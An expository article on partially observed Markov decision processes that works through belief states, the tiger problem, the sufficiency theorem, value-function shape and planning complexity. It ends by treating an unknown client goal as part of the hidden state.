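# Fixed and learned reward functions in partially observed decision problems

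## Partially observed decision problems and the place of the reward function in them

A partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step without seeing the full state of the world. Operations researchers developed the fully observed version, the Markov decision process or MDP, in the 1950s. Karl Johan Åström treated the case of incomplete state information in 1965, and artificial intelligence researchers later adopted the model for robot navigation and planning. Both models include a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. Whoever states the problem supplies the reward function along with the rest of the model, so the agent does not have to work out what is worth pursuing.

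### The Markov decision process

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP as a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T$ and a reward function $R$. For example, a shopping agent orders coffee for an office from one online shop, and we assume for now that it can see the shop's shelf. The two states are coffee in stock and coffee out of stock. The agent's actions each day are to order a packet, check the shop's web listing, or wait.

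The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose coffee that is in stock today will be in stock tomorrow with probability 0.8, and coffee that is out of stock today will be back tomorrow with probability 0.4. Ordering one packet does not affect availability, so these probabilities are the same for all three actions. The reward function $R(s,a)$ gives 10 for an order when the coffee is in stock and −5 for an order when it is not, because the office then pays for delivery and gets nothing. Checking the listing has a reward of −1, and waiting has a reward of 0.

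"Markov" means that the next state and the expected reward depend only on the current state and action. If last week's stock helped to predict tomorrow's even for someone who knew today's, the modeller would have left something out of the state, perhaps the shop's delivery schedule.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and in an MDP it can simply name an action for each state. To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole run of rewards. The usual choice is the discounted return,

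$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that checks the listing today, orders successfully tomorrow and waits ever after has a return of $-1+0.9\times 10=8$. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite. Kaelbling and colleagues also give it a more concrete reading: the discounted sum equals the expected total reward when the run stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, as if the office had one chance in ten each day of closing its account.

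Since the shelf changes at random, one policy can lead to many different returns. The expected return is their average, weighted by probability, and an optimal policy makes it as large as possible. If the agent can see the shelf, the optimal policy is to order when there is coffee and wait when there is none.

### Hidden states, histories and beliefs

The real shopping agent cannot see the shelf, only a listing that lags behind the actual stock. To model this, a POMDP adds two components to the MDP: a set of possible observations and an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, which gives the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has brought the world to state $s'$. Suppose that checking the listing returns "available" with probability 0.9 when the coffee is in stock and 0.3 when it is not. Waiting gives the agent no information, and neither does ordering, since the shop sends the same automatic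 confirmation whether or not a packet ships.

A policy can now no longer depend on the state. It could depend on the latest observation alone, but Kaelbling and colleagues point out what that would mean for a robot in an office building, which would do the same thing in every corridor that looked the same. The agent needs memory. Its history is everything it has done and observed so far,

$$h_t=(a_0,o_1,a_1,o_2,\dots,a_{t-1},o_t),$$

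and a policy for a POMDP is, in general, a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. Even the coffee problem has four possible pairs of action and observation per day, so after ten days there are $4^{10}$ histories, a little over a million.

The belief state is a much smaller object: the agent's probability distribution over hidden states, given its history. The agent computes it one step at a time by Bayes' rule. If $b$ is the old belief, and the agent takes action $a$ and observes $o$, the new belief is

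$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)} .$$

The sum in the numerator carries the old belief forward through the transition probabilities, the factor $O$ multiplies the result by the probability of the observation in each state, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. Suppose the agent starts at 0.5 for "in stock" and checks the listing. Carrying the belief forward a day gives $0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.4=0.6$. If the listing then reads "available", the belief rises to $0.54/(0.54+0.12)$, about 0.82. If it reads "unavailable", the belief falls to $0.06/(0.06+0.28)$, about 0.18.

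If the agent assigns probability $p$ to the coffee being in stock, ordering has an expected reward of $10p-5(1-p)=15p-5$. This is about 7.3 after the good news and −2.4 after the bad. Waiting has a reward of zero, so ordering is better whenever $p$ exceeds one third. The agent can't calculate this from only a best guess about the state. At $p=0.4$ the coffee is more likely to be out of stock, so an agent that acted on that guess would wait, although ordering has an expected reward of 1. When the agent knows the reward function, the belief state is a sufficient statistic, which means it retains everything from the history that the agent needs to choose optimally.

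The listing check has a negative reward of its own, so it is worth doing only if it leads to better orders later. POMDP theory has no separate category for such information-gathering actions. In the treatment of Kaelbling and colleagues, the same expected return accounts for an action's immediate reward, its effect on the state and the information it provides.

### Reward function and reward signal

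In this literature, "reward" can mean either the reward function or a reward signal, which are easy to confuse because both are numeric and often written $R$. The reward function is part of the problem's definition. A reward signal is a number the agent receives while acting, and it may be absent, noisy or wrong.

An agent planning in a POMDP knows the reward function but usually does not observe the rewards. The shopping agent knows that an order is worth 10 or −5, but after placing one it does not know which reward it received, because that depends on the shelf. *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) notes that an agent that does not know the state does not know the reward either, which is why writers on POMDPs typically let actions depend only on past actions and observations. The shopping agent can still plan, because it needs only the reward function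 and its belief to work out the expected reward of an order, $15p-5$.

If a receipt does arrive, it is evidence about the state. An agent with a belief of 0.82 that places an order and hears nothing will put the chance of coffee the next day at about 0.73. If it learns that the order earned −5, it knows that the shelf was empty and puts the next day's chance at 0.4. Izadi and Precup (2005), in *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, built a belief update that uses rewards in this way and found that it improved speed and solution quality on several standard test problems. Cao and Guo (2007), in *Partially observable markov decision processes with reward information*, add that an optimal policy with access to past rewards does no worse than one without.

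Baisero and Amato (2021) argue in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* that a POMDP should not include the reward among the observations by default. In their view, rewards exist to rank behaviours by how well they solve a task, and are not a feature of the environment in the way that states and observations are. Rewards are often available during training but not once the system is in use. An agent that observes its rewards can make inferences from them, so it faces a different problem from the one the POMDP describes.

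Baisero and Amato also show that a predictive state representation, which uses the probabilities of future observations instead of hidden states, can predict observations as well as the corresponding POMDP and still fail to determine the rewards. In their example, an agent in a corridor of five cells must repeatedly load at one end and unload at the other. The problem has ten states, five positions with and without a load, but five numbers are enough to predict all future observations because these depend only on the agent's position. The reward also depends on the load, so someone who knew everything about the observations would still need another source of information to learn what the agent was supposed to do.

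Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn to act by trial in an environment they do not fully know. Such an agent receives reward signals and need not have the reward function. *A Survey of POMDP Solution Techniques* accordingly includes rewards in a learning agent's history, which consists of triples of observation, action and reward. A shopping agent that learns this way would get a score from the office after every order and would have to discover which orders score well.

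Cao and Guo noticed that whether the agent knows the function and whether it sees the signal are independent questions, so that there are four problems and not two:

| | The agent sees the reward signal | The agent does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent knows the reward function** | Planning in which past rewards serve as extra evidence about the state | Ordinary POMDP planning |
| **The agent does not know the reward function** | Reinforcement learning | Nothing the agent receives bears on its goal, unless the evidence comes from another source, such as a person |

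Reinforcement learning still needs a reward function. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward for an action in a state as a random draw from a distribution $q(\cdot\mid s,a)$. They assume that $q$ is stationary, meaning it doesn't change over time, and the learning depends on this assumption. In the simplest model they describe, each reward is 0 or 1, and the agent starts with a Beta distribution over the unknown chance of a 1. If the shopping agent starts with a uniform prior, Beta(1,1), and seven of its first ten orders please the office, its distribution becomes Beta(8,4), with a mean of two thirds, and further orders will narrow the estimate.

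The scores narrow the agent's uncertainty about $q$ because they all come from the same $q$. If the office had switched its preference from light roast to dark after the fifth order, the average of ten scores would describe neither taste. The agent doesn't know the function at first, but the function is fixed before the first score, and the agent's actions don't change it. The signal only gives the agent information about the function, and that information can be wrong. If the office's feedback form records every score as a 1, the agent will wrongly learn that all orders are equally good, and the office will keep getting bad coffee.

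### Where the numbers come from

Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that most work on model-based Bayesian reinforcement learning treats the transition probabilities as unknown and the reward function as known. They attribute this to the difficulty of modeling the dynamics of many domains in advance, "whereas the reward function is set by domain knowledge". In their running example, an online retailer knows without running an experiment that its reward is profit.

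*POMDP File Grammar*, the specification of a text format for POMDPs, shows how a modeller sets a reward function in practice. The modeller enters a discount factor, declares whether the values in the file are rewards or costs, and enters the numbers, either for single cases or for whole rows at a time. Any reward the modeller does not enter counts as zero, so if the modeller forgets a line, no error message appears and the agent is indifferent to the outcome in question.

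In control theory, an engineer usually writes down a cost instead of a reward. For a heating system, the cost at each moment might be $(x-x^*)^2+\lambda u^2$, where $x$ is the room's temperature, $x^*$ the desired temperature and $u$ the heating power. The controller minimises the expected total cost, which is the same as maximising the expected total reward when the reward is minus the cost. The physics of the building determines how $x$ responds to $u$, but the engineer chooses $\lambda$, the weight on heating power relative to discomfort, often by trying a value and looking at how the controller behaves.

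Decision theory starts from a person's preferences instead. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if someone's preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions, there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. If $u$ represents these preferences, so does $\alpha u+\beta$ for any constant $\beta$ and any positive $\alpha$, so the zero point and the unit are conventions, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

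In the coffee problem, doubling every reward and adding 3 does not change when the agent should order. A successful order is now worth 23, a failed one −7, and waiting 3, so ordering beats waiting when $23p-7(1-p)$ exceeds 3, which is still when $p$ exceeds one third. This threshold depends on how the differences between rewards compare, and success still gains twice as much over waiting as failure loses. If success were worth 20 in the original problem, with failure and waiting still at −5 and 0, the agent would rank the outcomes the same way but would order at any $p$ above one fifth.

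Adding a constant $\beta$ to the reward at every step of an endless discounted problem adds $\beta/(1-\gamma)$ to the return of every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The ranking can change when the agent's actions affect how many steps are rewarded. *A Survey of POMDP Solution Techniques* describes a common way to make an agent seek a goal, which is to give it a reward of −1 at every step until it arrives, without discounting. If 2 is added to the reward at each of those steps but not in the goal state, the agent gets 1 per step until it arrives, so it does best by never arriving.

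The choice of unit is otherwise harmless for an agent with a single reward function, but it matters when an agent has to weigh candidate reward functions against each other, because each has its own unit.

The engineer's cost function and the decision theorist's utility function have different origins, but both are given before the agent first acts, and the agent's uncertainty is about the world. Many agents have no settled function to maximise. The person they work for may know the goal but never have written it down, may not have decided on one, or may change it later, possibly because of something the agent did. The definition of a POMDP leaves open what such an agent should do.

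## The tiger problem: why a belief about the state is enough when the reward is known

The shopping agent could replace its whole history with one number, the probability that the coffee was in stock. The tiger problem is the usual example for explaining why this loses nothing. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) used this variant of an old puzzle to study when an agent should give up some reward to get information.

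An agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a treasure. At each step, the agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. In the version Kaelbling and colleagues later worked out in detail, the agent gets a reward of 10 for finding the treasure, −100 for meeting the tiger and −1 for listening. An agent that listens hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85 and on the wrong side with probability 0.15. Opening a door ends the round, and the tiger then goes behind either door with equal probability.

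Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the tiger is on the left. At the start $p=0.5$, and opening either door has an expected reward of $0.5\times10-0.5\times100=-45$, so the agent does better to listen. Listening does not move the tiger, which makes Bayes' rule simple here. After a sound from the left, the new probability is

$$p'=\frac{0.85\,p}{0.85\,p+0.15\,(1-p)},$$

and after a sound from the right, 0.85 and 0.15 change places.

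One sound from the left raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.85. The right-hand door is now the safer one, but opening it has an expected reward of $0.85\times10-0.15\times100=-6.5$, because the penalty for meeting the tiger is ten times the reward for finding the treasure. The agent therefore listens again. A second sound from the left raises $p$ to about 0.97, and the expected reward for opening the right-hand door rises to about 6.7. If the second sound comes from the right instead, $p$ returns to 0.5, and the agent has lost two points by listening twice.

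The rule is easier to follow in terms of odds. A sound from the left multiplies $p/(1-p)$ by $0.85/0.15$, about 5.7, and a sound from the right divides it by the same factor. The order of the sounds does not matter, and a sound on one side cancels a sound on the other. An agent that has heard left, right, left, left has the same belief as one that has heard left, left. It only needs to remember the number of left sounds minus the number of right sounds since it last opened a door.

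### How long to listen

If the agent has only one decision left, it should open the right-hand door when $10p-100(1-p)=110p-100$ exceeds −1, which is when $p$ is above 0.9. With many rounds ahead, listening also delays the next treasure. Kaelbling and colleagues solved the discounted problem with no last round and found that the best plan is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other, then open the door on the other side.

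A rough calculation without discounting shows why the answer is two. A round here means all the listening plus opening a door at the end.

| Lead required before opening | Chance of finding the treasure | Average number of sounds | Expected reward per round | Expected reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 1 | −7.5 | −3.75 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 0.98 |

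An agent that waits for a lead of three earns more per round but completes fewer rounds, so its reward per step is lower. The best lead also depends on how accurately the agent hears. When Kaelbling and colleagues reduced that accuracy from 0.85 to 0.65, the best plan required a lead of five.

### The proof that the belief is enough

By the sufficiency theorem, a POMDP has an optimal policy that chooses actions from the agent's belief state alone. The highest expected return the agent can get from any point onwards depends on its history only through that belief. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, credits this result to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). The proof below assumes that there are finitely many states, actions and observations, and that the agent knows the transition probabilities, observation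 probabilities, reward function and starting belief.

Write $b_t(s)$ for the probability of state $s$ given the history $h_t$, and suppose the agent takes action $a$. The probability that the world moves to $s'$ and the agent then observes $o$ is

$$\Pr(s',o\mid h_t,a)=O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b_t(s).$$

This holds because the world is Markov and the agent chose $a$ using only $h_t$. If the agent had used other information, its choice might be a clue to the state. Summing over $s'$ gives the probability of the observation, $\Pr(o\mid b_t,a)$, and dividing by that probability gives the new belief. This is the update rule from the previous section, which we write as $b_{t+1}=\tau(b_t,a,o)$.

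The right-hand side depends on the history only through $b_t$. So if two agents have the same belief and take the same action, they have the same chance of making each observation, and if they make the same observation, they again have the same belief.

The reward function does not appear in this step, but reward signals can. Like the receipt in the coffee problem, a reward the agent sees can be evidence about the state, so the modeller has to include it in the observation $o$. A reward depends on the state before the move, while $O$ depends on the state after it, so the modeller may also have to enlarge the state to include the previous one. This makes no difference in the standard tiger problem. An agent that gets 10 for opening the right-hand door knows that the tiger was on the left, but the problem has reset by then, so the new belief is 0.5 in any case.

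Now take the immediate reward. Given its history, the agent's expected reward for action $a$ is

$$\rho(b_t,a)=\sum_s b_t(s)\,R(s,a).$$

This line assumes that the agent knows $R$, which it needs to calculate the sum, and that $R$ depends only on the current state and action. If listening for the tenth time in a round gave a reward of $-5$ instead of $-1$, a belief about the tiger would not be enough to calculate the reward for listening, because the agent would also need to know how many times it had listened. The modeller could fix this by adding the count to the state.

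Cassandra and colleagues argue that the agent cannot gain reward by deluding itself, even though the formula appears to reward it just for believing that it is in a good state. Bayes' rule determines the agent's beliefs, so the agent cannot choose them. Kaelbling and colleagues add that the agent's model of transitions and observations must be correct. A belief of 0.97 is then right 97% of the time, and $\rho$ is the true expected reward.

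What remains is to deal with the future. Let $V_n(h)$ be the highest expected return the agent can get in its next $n$ steps, starting from history $h$. With no steps left this is zero for every history. Suppose that with $n-1$ steps left it depends only on the belief, so that we can write $V_{n-1}(b)$. Then with $n$ steps left,

$$V_n(h)=\max_a\Big[\rho(b,a)+\gamma\sum_o \Pr(o\mid b,a)\,V_{n-1}\big(\tau(b,a,o)\big)\Big],$$

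where $b$ is the belief that $h$ produces. Everything inside the brackets depends on $b$ and $a$ alone, so $V_n$ depends only on the belief too. By induction, this is true for any number of steps.

The equation can split the return into a reward now and a discounted return later only because the return is a sum. Past rewards and penalties add the same amount to the total under every future plan, so they don't affect which plan is best. Suppose the agent instead wanted the best chance of ending the round with a positive total. One agent might reach a belief of 0.97 after two sounds, and another after twelve because its early sounds disagreed. If both then find the treasure, the first agent ends with 8 and the second with −2. Both had the same belief about the tiger, but only the first could succeed, so an agent with this goal would also need to track its running total.

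For the endless problem, the largest reward in either direction is 100, so everything after step $n$ can change the return by at most $100\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$. This shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, and the values $V_n$ approach a function $V^*$ that satisfies

$$V^*(b)=\max_a\Big[\rho(b,a)+\gamma\sum_o \Pr(o\mid b,a)\,V^*\big(\tau(b,a,o)\big)\Big].$$

This is a Bellman equation, the standard equation for the value of a fully observed decision problem. It has one bounded solution, and an agent that always takes the action whose bracketed expression is largest behaves optimally. The agent doesn't need to randomise, because a random mixture of actions is worth the average of their values, which can't exceed the largest. The original problem has become an MDP whose states are beliefs, called the belief MDP. It is fully observed because the agent always knows its own belief.

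Yuškevič (1976), in *Reduction of a Markov decision model with incomplete information*, extended the reduction to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, again for a known starting distribution. This distribution plays a small part in the proof, but getting it wrong can lead to bad decisions. An agent that starts a round with belief 0.9 that the tiger is on the left, when the true probability is 0.5, may hear one sound from the left, raise its belief to 0.98 and open the right door, whose expected reward is really −6.5. Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, review conditions under which later observations correct a wrong starting belief. In the tiger problem, opening the first door corrects it, because every agent's belief is 0.5 afterward.

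### Other summaries of the history

The proof needed two properties of the belief, and any other summary that has them also works. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) states them in general form. The summary and the action together must determine the expected immediate reward and the probabilities of the next summary. The lead in the tiger problem has both properties. Because it is a whole number, an agent can follow the optimal plan by counting, without calculating probabilities.

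A record of the last two sounds is not enough to choose the right action. An agent that has heard left, right, left has a lead of one on the left and a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is there. An agent that has heard only right, left has a lead of zero and a belief of 0.5. If the next sound comes from the left, the first agent should open the right-hand door and the second should listen again. An agent that remembered only the last two sounds would have to do the same thing in both cases, because those sounds are the same.

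Sinha and Mahajan give an example in which the loss is easy to calculate. An agent moves along an endless row of cells, many of which look alike. In each cell, one action earns 1 and moves the agent forward, and the other earns −1 and sends it back to the start. An agent that remembers its past actions always knows where it is, so it never makes a mistake and has a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 when $\gamma=0.9$. The best fixed rule that picks an action from the current observation alone has a return of about 4.

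The belief state has an advantage over these shortcuts because the same belief works for every reward function of state and action, whereas the number of sounds an agent must count depends on the rewards. A counter that stops at two is enough when the penalty for opening the tiger's door is 100. If the penalty were 10,000, the agent would need to listen for longer and count past two, but it would update its belief in the same way.

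An agent needs a model of its environment to compute a belief. Sinha and Mahajan point out that an agent still learning how its environment works cannot calculate a belief state in the ordinary way, which is why learning systems often use summaries, such as a window of recent observations, and accept some loss.

### The shape of the value function

The belief MDP has infinitely many states, since $p$ can be any number between 0 and 1. Even so, Smallwood and Sondik (1973) proved in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* that its value function is piecewise linear and convex when the number of remaining steps is finite.

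With one step left in the tiger problem, opening the left door is worth $10-110p$, listening is worth −1 and opening the right door is worth $110p-100$. Each of these is linear in $p$, and the value function is the maximum of the three. It falls from 10 at $p=0$ to −1 at $p=0.1$, stays level until $p=0.9$ and climbs back to 10 at $p=1$.

With two steps left and no discounting, the optimal value function has five linear pieces. For $p$ between 0.39 and 0.61, the agent should listen twice, which is worth −2. Between 0.61 and 0.98, it should listen and then open the right-hand door only if the sound came from the left, which is worth $24.2p-16.85$. Above 0.98, it should listen and then open that door whatever it hears, which is worth $110p-101$, because a single sound from the right would still leave $p$ above 0.9. Below 0.39, the plans and values are the mirror image. Kaelbling and colleagues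 noticed that the agent never has a reason to open a door first when two steps remain. The tiger would then move, leaving the agent nothing useful to do on its last step, so it may as well listen first and choose a door afterwards.

The same argument works in general. A complete plan such as "listen; if the sound is from the left, open the right door; otherwise listen again" has one expected return if the tiger is on the left and another if it is on the right. The plan's value at a belief is the average of the two, weighted by $p$ and $1-p$, so its graph against $p$ is a straight line. With finitely many steps there are finitely many plans, and the best value at each belief is the maximum over their lines. The graph of this maximum is made of straight pieces and bends only upwards. With more than two states, the lines become planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents. Each plan's value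 is linear in the belief because $\rho(b,a)$ is a weighted average of rewards, so the shape depends on the same assumption about the reward function as the sufficiency proof.

Because the graph bends upward, free information never lowers the agent's expected reward. An observation splits the current belief into several possible new ones that average out to the old one, and on a convex graph the average of the values at the new beliefs is at least the value at the old belief. The two can be equal. Suppose the agent has one decision left, has a belief of 0.5 and can hear one sound for free. The sound will move its belief to 0.85 or 0.15, both of which lie on the flat part of the graph where the value is −1, so hearing it doesn't raise the agent's expected reward. Two free sounds would agree with probability 0.745, and the agent could then open a door with an expected reward of 6.7. Hearing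 two sounds therefore raises its expected reward from −1 to about 4.7.

With an infinite horizon, the value function is still convex but may have infinitely many pieces. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* (Sondik, 1978) identified a class of policies, called finitely transient, for which the number of pieces stays finite. The tiger problem has an optimal policy of this kind. When Kaelbling and colleagues computed its value function for increasingly long horizons, the structure of the plan stopped changing at 56 steps.

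### Planning is still hard

The theorem reduces what the agent has to remember, but finding the best policy can still take a lot of computation. In the tiger problem, a plan for $t$ steps specifies one of three actions to take now, another to take after each of the two possible observations, and so on, which gives $3^{2^t-1}$ plans. There are 27 for two steps, about 14 million for four and about 600 trillion for five. Most of these are not the best choice at any belief, and practical algorithms discard them early, but in the worst case the number of useful plans grows too fast for that to help.

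Garrido-Merchán collects the formal results. An algorithm can find an optimal policy for an ordinary MDP in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Planning for a finite-horizon POMDP is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists generally expect such problems to take exponential time. For some infinite-horizon POMDPs without discounting, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a good enough policy exists.

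Results from the early exact algorithms were consistent with this. The largest problem that Cassandra and colleagues tried had 23 states, 4 actions and 11 observations, and their program solved it in under half an hour. Four years later, Kaelbling and colleagues reported that the same algorithm became impractical at around 15 states and 15 observations. They reported good results on an 89-state problem by approximating the value function instead.

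One approximation that takes little computation is to act as if the state will become visible after the next step. Cassandra and colleagues warn that an agent planning this way never acts to gain information. It listens in the tiger problem only because listening has a smaller expected penalty than opening a door at random, and it opens a door as soon as $p$ passes 0.9. When hearing is 85% accurate, this happens to give the optimal lead of two. At 65%, the agent opens after a lead of four, one sound too early, because it misjudges the value of another sound even though its belief and reward function are correct.

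### Why the standard formulation fixes the reward function

The first reason is that no policy is best without a reward function. Suppose one agent opens a door after a lead of one, and another waits for a lead of two. If the penalty for opening the tiger's door is 100, the second agent does better, averaging 1.08 per step against −3.75 for the first. If the penalty is 20, the first agent does better, averaging 2.25 per step against about 1.74. If the penalty is 2, opening a door without listening at all would be better than either policy. Cassandra and colleagues found the same pattern when they made the tiger less dangerous. The best policy changed from listening repeatedly to listening once, and then to not listening. The doors, sounds and probabilities are identical in all these cases, so nothing the agent could learn about them would settle which policy to follow.

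A known reward function also lets the agent put a value on what it knows. The value function gives each belief a value in the same units as the treasure and the penalty for listening, so the agent can decide whether a sound is worth the penalty of 1. Measuring information in bits does not allow this comparison, because the first sound removes about 0.39 bits of the agent's initial one bit of uncertainty whether the treasure is worth 10 or 10,000.

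Finally, a fixed reward function separates learning about the state from evaluating it. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the agent as two components: a state estimator, which turns observations into beliefs, and a policy, which turns beliefs into actions. The estimator needs only the transition and observation probabilities, so an engineer can change the penalty for meeting the tiger without changing the estimator. A sound can change the agent's belief about where the tiger is but not the penalty for meeting it, so the agent can't make its prospects look better by listening selectively.

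The requirement that rewards add up over time is less restrictive than it may seem. Kaelbling and colleagues describe how a modeller can write a reward function for maximizing the probability of reaching a goal over a finite horizon, and how to convert some objectives that judge whole sequences of actions into sums of rewards. In both cases, the modeller must already know the objective. If the agent does not know the penalty for opening the tiger's door, it cannot calculate the expected reward $\rho(b,a)$ from a belief about the doors alone, and also needs a belief about the reward function.

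### Rewards that depend on the belief itself

In some problems, the only goal is to know the state. A wildlife surveyor, for example, may want to know where the tiger is without opening any doors. The natural reward then depends on the belief $p$, for instance $10\,|2p-1|$ per step, which is 0 at $p=0.5$, 7 at 0.85 and about 9.4 at 0.97.

Most of the sufficiency proof still holds after this change, because the update rule does not involve rewards and the induction needs only an immediate reward that the agent can compute from its belief and action. The belief is therefore still a sufficient statistic, and the Bellman equation still holds. The shape of the value function, however, depends on the reward. The formula $10\,|2p-1|$ is convex and made of two straight pieces, so the value function over a finite horizon is still convex and made of finitely many straight pieces. If the reward is a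 smooth convex curve, such as one based on the number of bits the agent has learned, the value function is still convex but no longer made of finitely many straight pieces, and algorithms that rely on the pieces can only approximate it. If the reward were higher for uncertain beliefs than for certain ones, the agent might do better by refusing free information.

A reward that depends only on the agent's belief can also be increased by a mistaken model. With the ordinary reward function, an agent that wrongly believed its hearing to be 99% accurate would open doors after one sound, meet the tiger 15% of the time and incur large penalties. It would overestimate its expected reward, but its actual rewards would still depend on where the tiger was. An agent with the same mistaken model and a reward of $10\,|2p-1|$ would hold a belief of 0.99 after one sound and receive 9.8, more than an agent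 with accurate beliefs would get for the same evidence. The argument that an agent cannot gain by deluding itself assumed a correct model, so it does not apply here.

When the reward is convex and made of finitely many linear pieces, the modeller can avoid this difficulty by rewarding the agent for a prediction instead. At every step the agent names a door and gets 10 if the tiger is there and −10 if it is not. An agent with belief $p$ that names the likelier door expects $10\,|2p-1|$, so the original and modified problems have the same solution for an agent with a correct model. The reward again depends only on the state and the action, so the overconfident agent averages 7.

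## The tiger problem with an unknown goal: treating the goal as part of the hidden state

Suppose the agent now opens doors on behalf of a client and doesn't know what the client wants. The client is either a treasure hunter or a zookeeper who has come to collect the tiger. Opening the door the client wants has a reward of 10, opening the other door has a reward of −100, and listening still has a reward of −1. After each opening the tiger goes behind a random door, as before, but the client stays the same. The agent knows these reward values but never observes the rewards it receives.

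The client's goal is an example of a goal parameter $\theta$, an unknown quantity that determines which of several candidate reward functions is correct. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the tiger is on the left and $q$ its probability that the client is the zookeeper. If the agent knows that the tiger is on the left ($p=1$), opening the left door has an expected reward of $10q-100(1-q)=110q-100$, and opening the right door has an expected reward of $10-110q$. At $q=0.5$, both are −45. The sounds carry information only about the tiger, so listening can't raise these expected rewards. An agent that can only listen and open doors does best to listen forever, because the reward of −1 for listening is better than −45.

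### Why a belief about the tiger is not enough

The sufficiency proof used the reward function to calculate the expected immediate reward $\rho(b,a)$ from a belief about the state. An agent that doesn't know the reward function can't do this from its belief about the tiger alone. For example, two agents may each have heard two sounds from the left, so that both have $p=0.97$. If one agent's client has mentioned a job at the zoo and the other's has asked what gold sells for, the first agent should open the left door and the second should open the right door, although they have the same belief about the tiger.

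The obvious remedy is to keep a belief about the goal as well, so that the agent remembers both $p$ and $q$. This still isn't enough. Suppose both are 0.5, and the client, who happens to know where the tiger is, truthfully asks for the left door. A zookeeper would ask for it if the tiger were on the left, and a treasure hunter would ask for it if the tiger were on the right. The request therefore rules out two of the four combinations:

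| Tiger and client | Reward for opening left | Probability before the request | Probability after the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger left, zookeeper | 10 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Tiger left, treasure hunter | −100 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Tiger right, zookeeper | −100 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Tiger right, treasure hunter | 10 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Expected reward for opening left | | −45 | 10 |

After the request, $p$ and $q$ are both still 0.5. The agent doesn't know where the tiger is or what the client wants, but it knows which door to open. An agent that has heard nothing has the same $p$ and $q$ but should leave both doors shut.

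Two separate beliefs are enough if the tiger's position and the client's goal start out independent and each observation depends on only one of them. They then stay independent, and the probability of each combination is a product of the two beliefs. In that case the probability $g$ that the left door is the one the client wants is $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$, which can be rewritten as

$$2g-1=(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

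If $q=0.5$, the right-hand side is zero and $g$ is 0.5 for every value of $p$, which is why listening alone couldn't help.

### Putting the goal into the hidden state

The repair is to treat the pair $(s,\theta)$ as the hidden state. The tiger problem then has four hidden states, the four rows of the table, and the agent keeps a joint belief $b(s,\theta)$, a probability distribution over pairs of world state and goal parameter. The world state moves as it did before and the goal parameter stays where it is, so the new transition function is

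$$T\big((s,\theta),a,(s',\theta')\big)=T(s,a,s')\,\mathbf 1[\theta'=\theta],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the goal is unchanged and 0 otherwise. Observations may now depend on the goal as well as the state. Bayes' rule gives

$$b'(s',\theta)=\frac{O(s',\theta,a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s,\theta)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)},$$

and the expected immediate reward is

$$\rho(b,a)=\sum_{s,\theta} b(s,\theta)\,R(s,a;\theta).$$

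This is an ordinary POMDP with a known reward function. The function $R(s,a;\theta)$ is part of the problem's definition, but the agent doesn't know the value of $\theta$. The proof of the sufficiency theorem holds unchanged with $(s,\theta)$ in place of $s$, so the joint belief is a sufficient statistic. The value function is also convex in the joint belief, so free information about the goal never lowers the agent's expected reward.

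The agent needs to start with a joint distribution over the state and the goal, because the two may be related before it observes anything. A zoo, for instance, might send a keeper only to buildings where the tiger is known to favour the left-hand room. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) allows for this in its model of a robot helping a person, which begins with a distribution $P_0(s_0,\theta)$ over pairs of initial state and goal.

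A program can store the joint belief as a belief $f(\theta)$ about the unknown parameter and a separate belief $h(s;\theta)$ about the state for each possible value of that parameter. *Online Learning for Unknown Partially Observable MDPs* (Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar, 2021) does this for an agent that knows its cost function but not the transition probabilities. After the client's request in the tiger problem, $f$ is 0.5 for each goal, and $h$ places the tiger on the left with certainty if the client is a zookeeper and on the right with certainty if the client is a treasure hunter. Averaging the two state beliefs gives $p=0.5$ and loses what the agent learned about how the tiger's location depends on the client's goal. The paper's algorithm avoids this loss by sampling one parameter value from $f$ and planning for a while as if that value were correct, using the state belief that goes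 with it.

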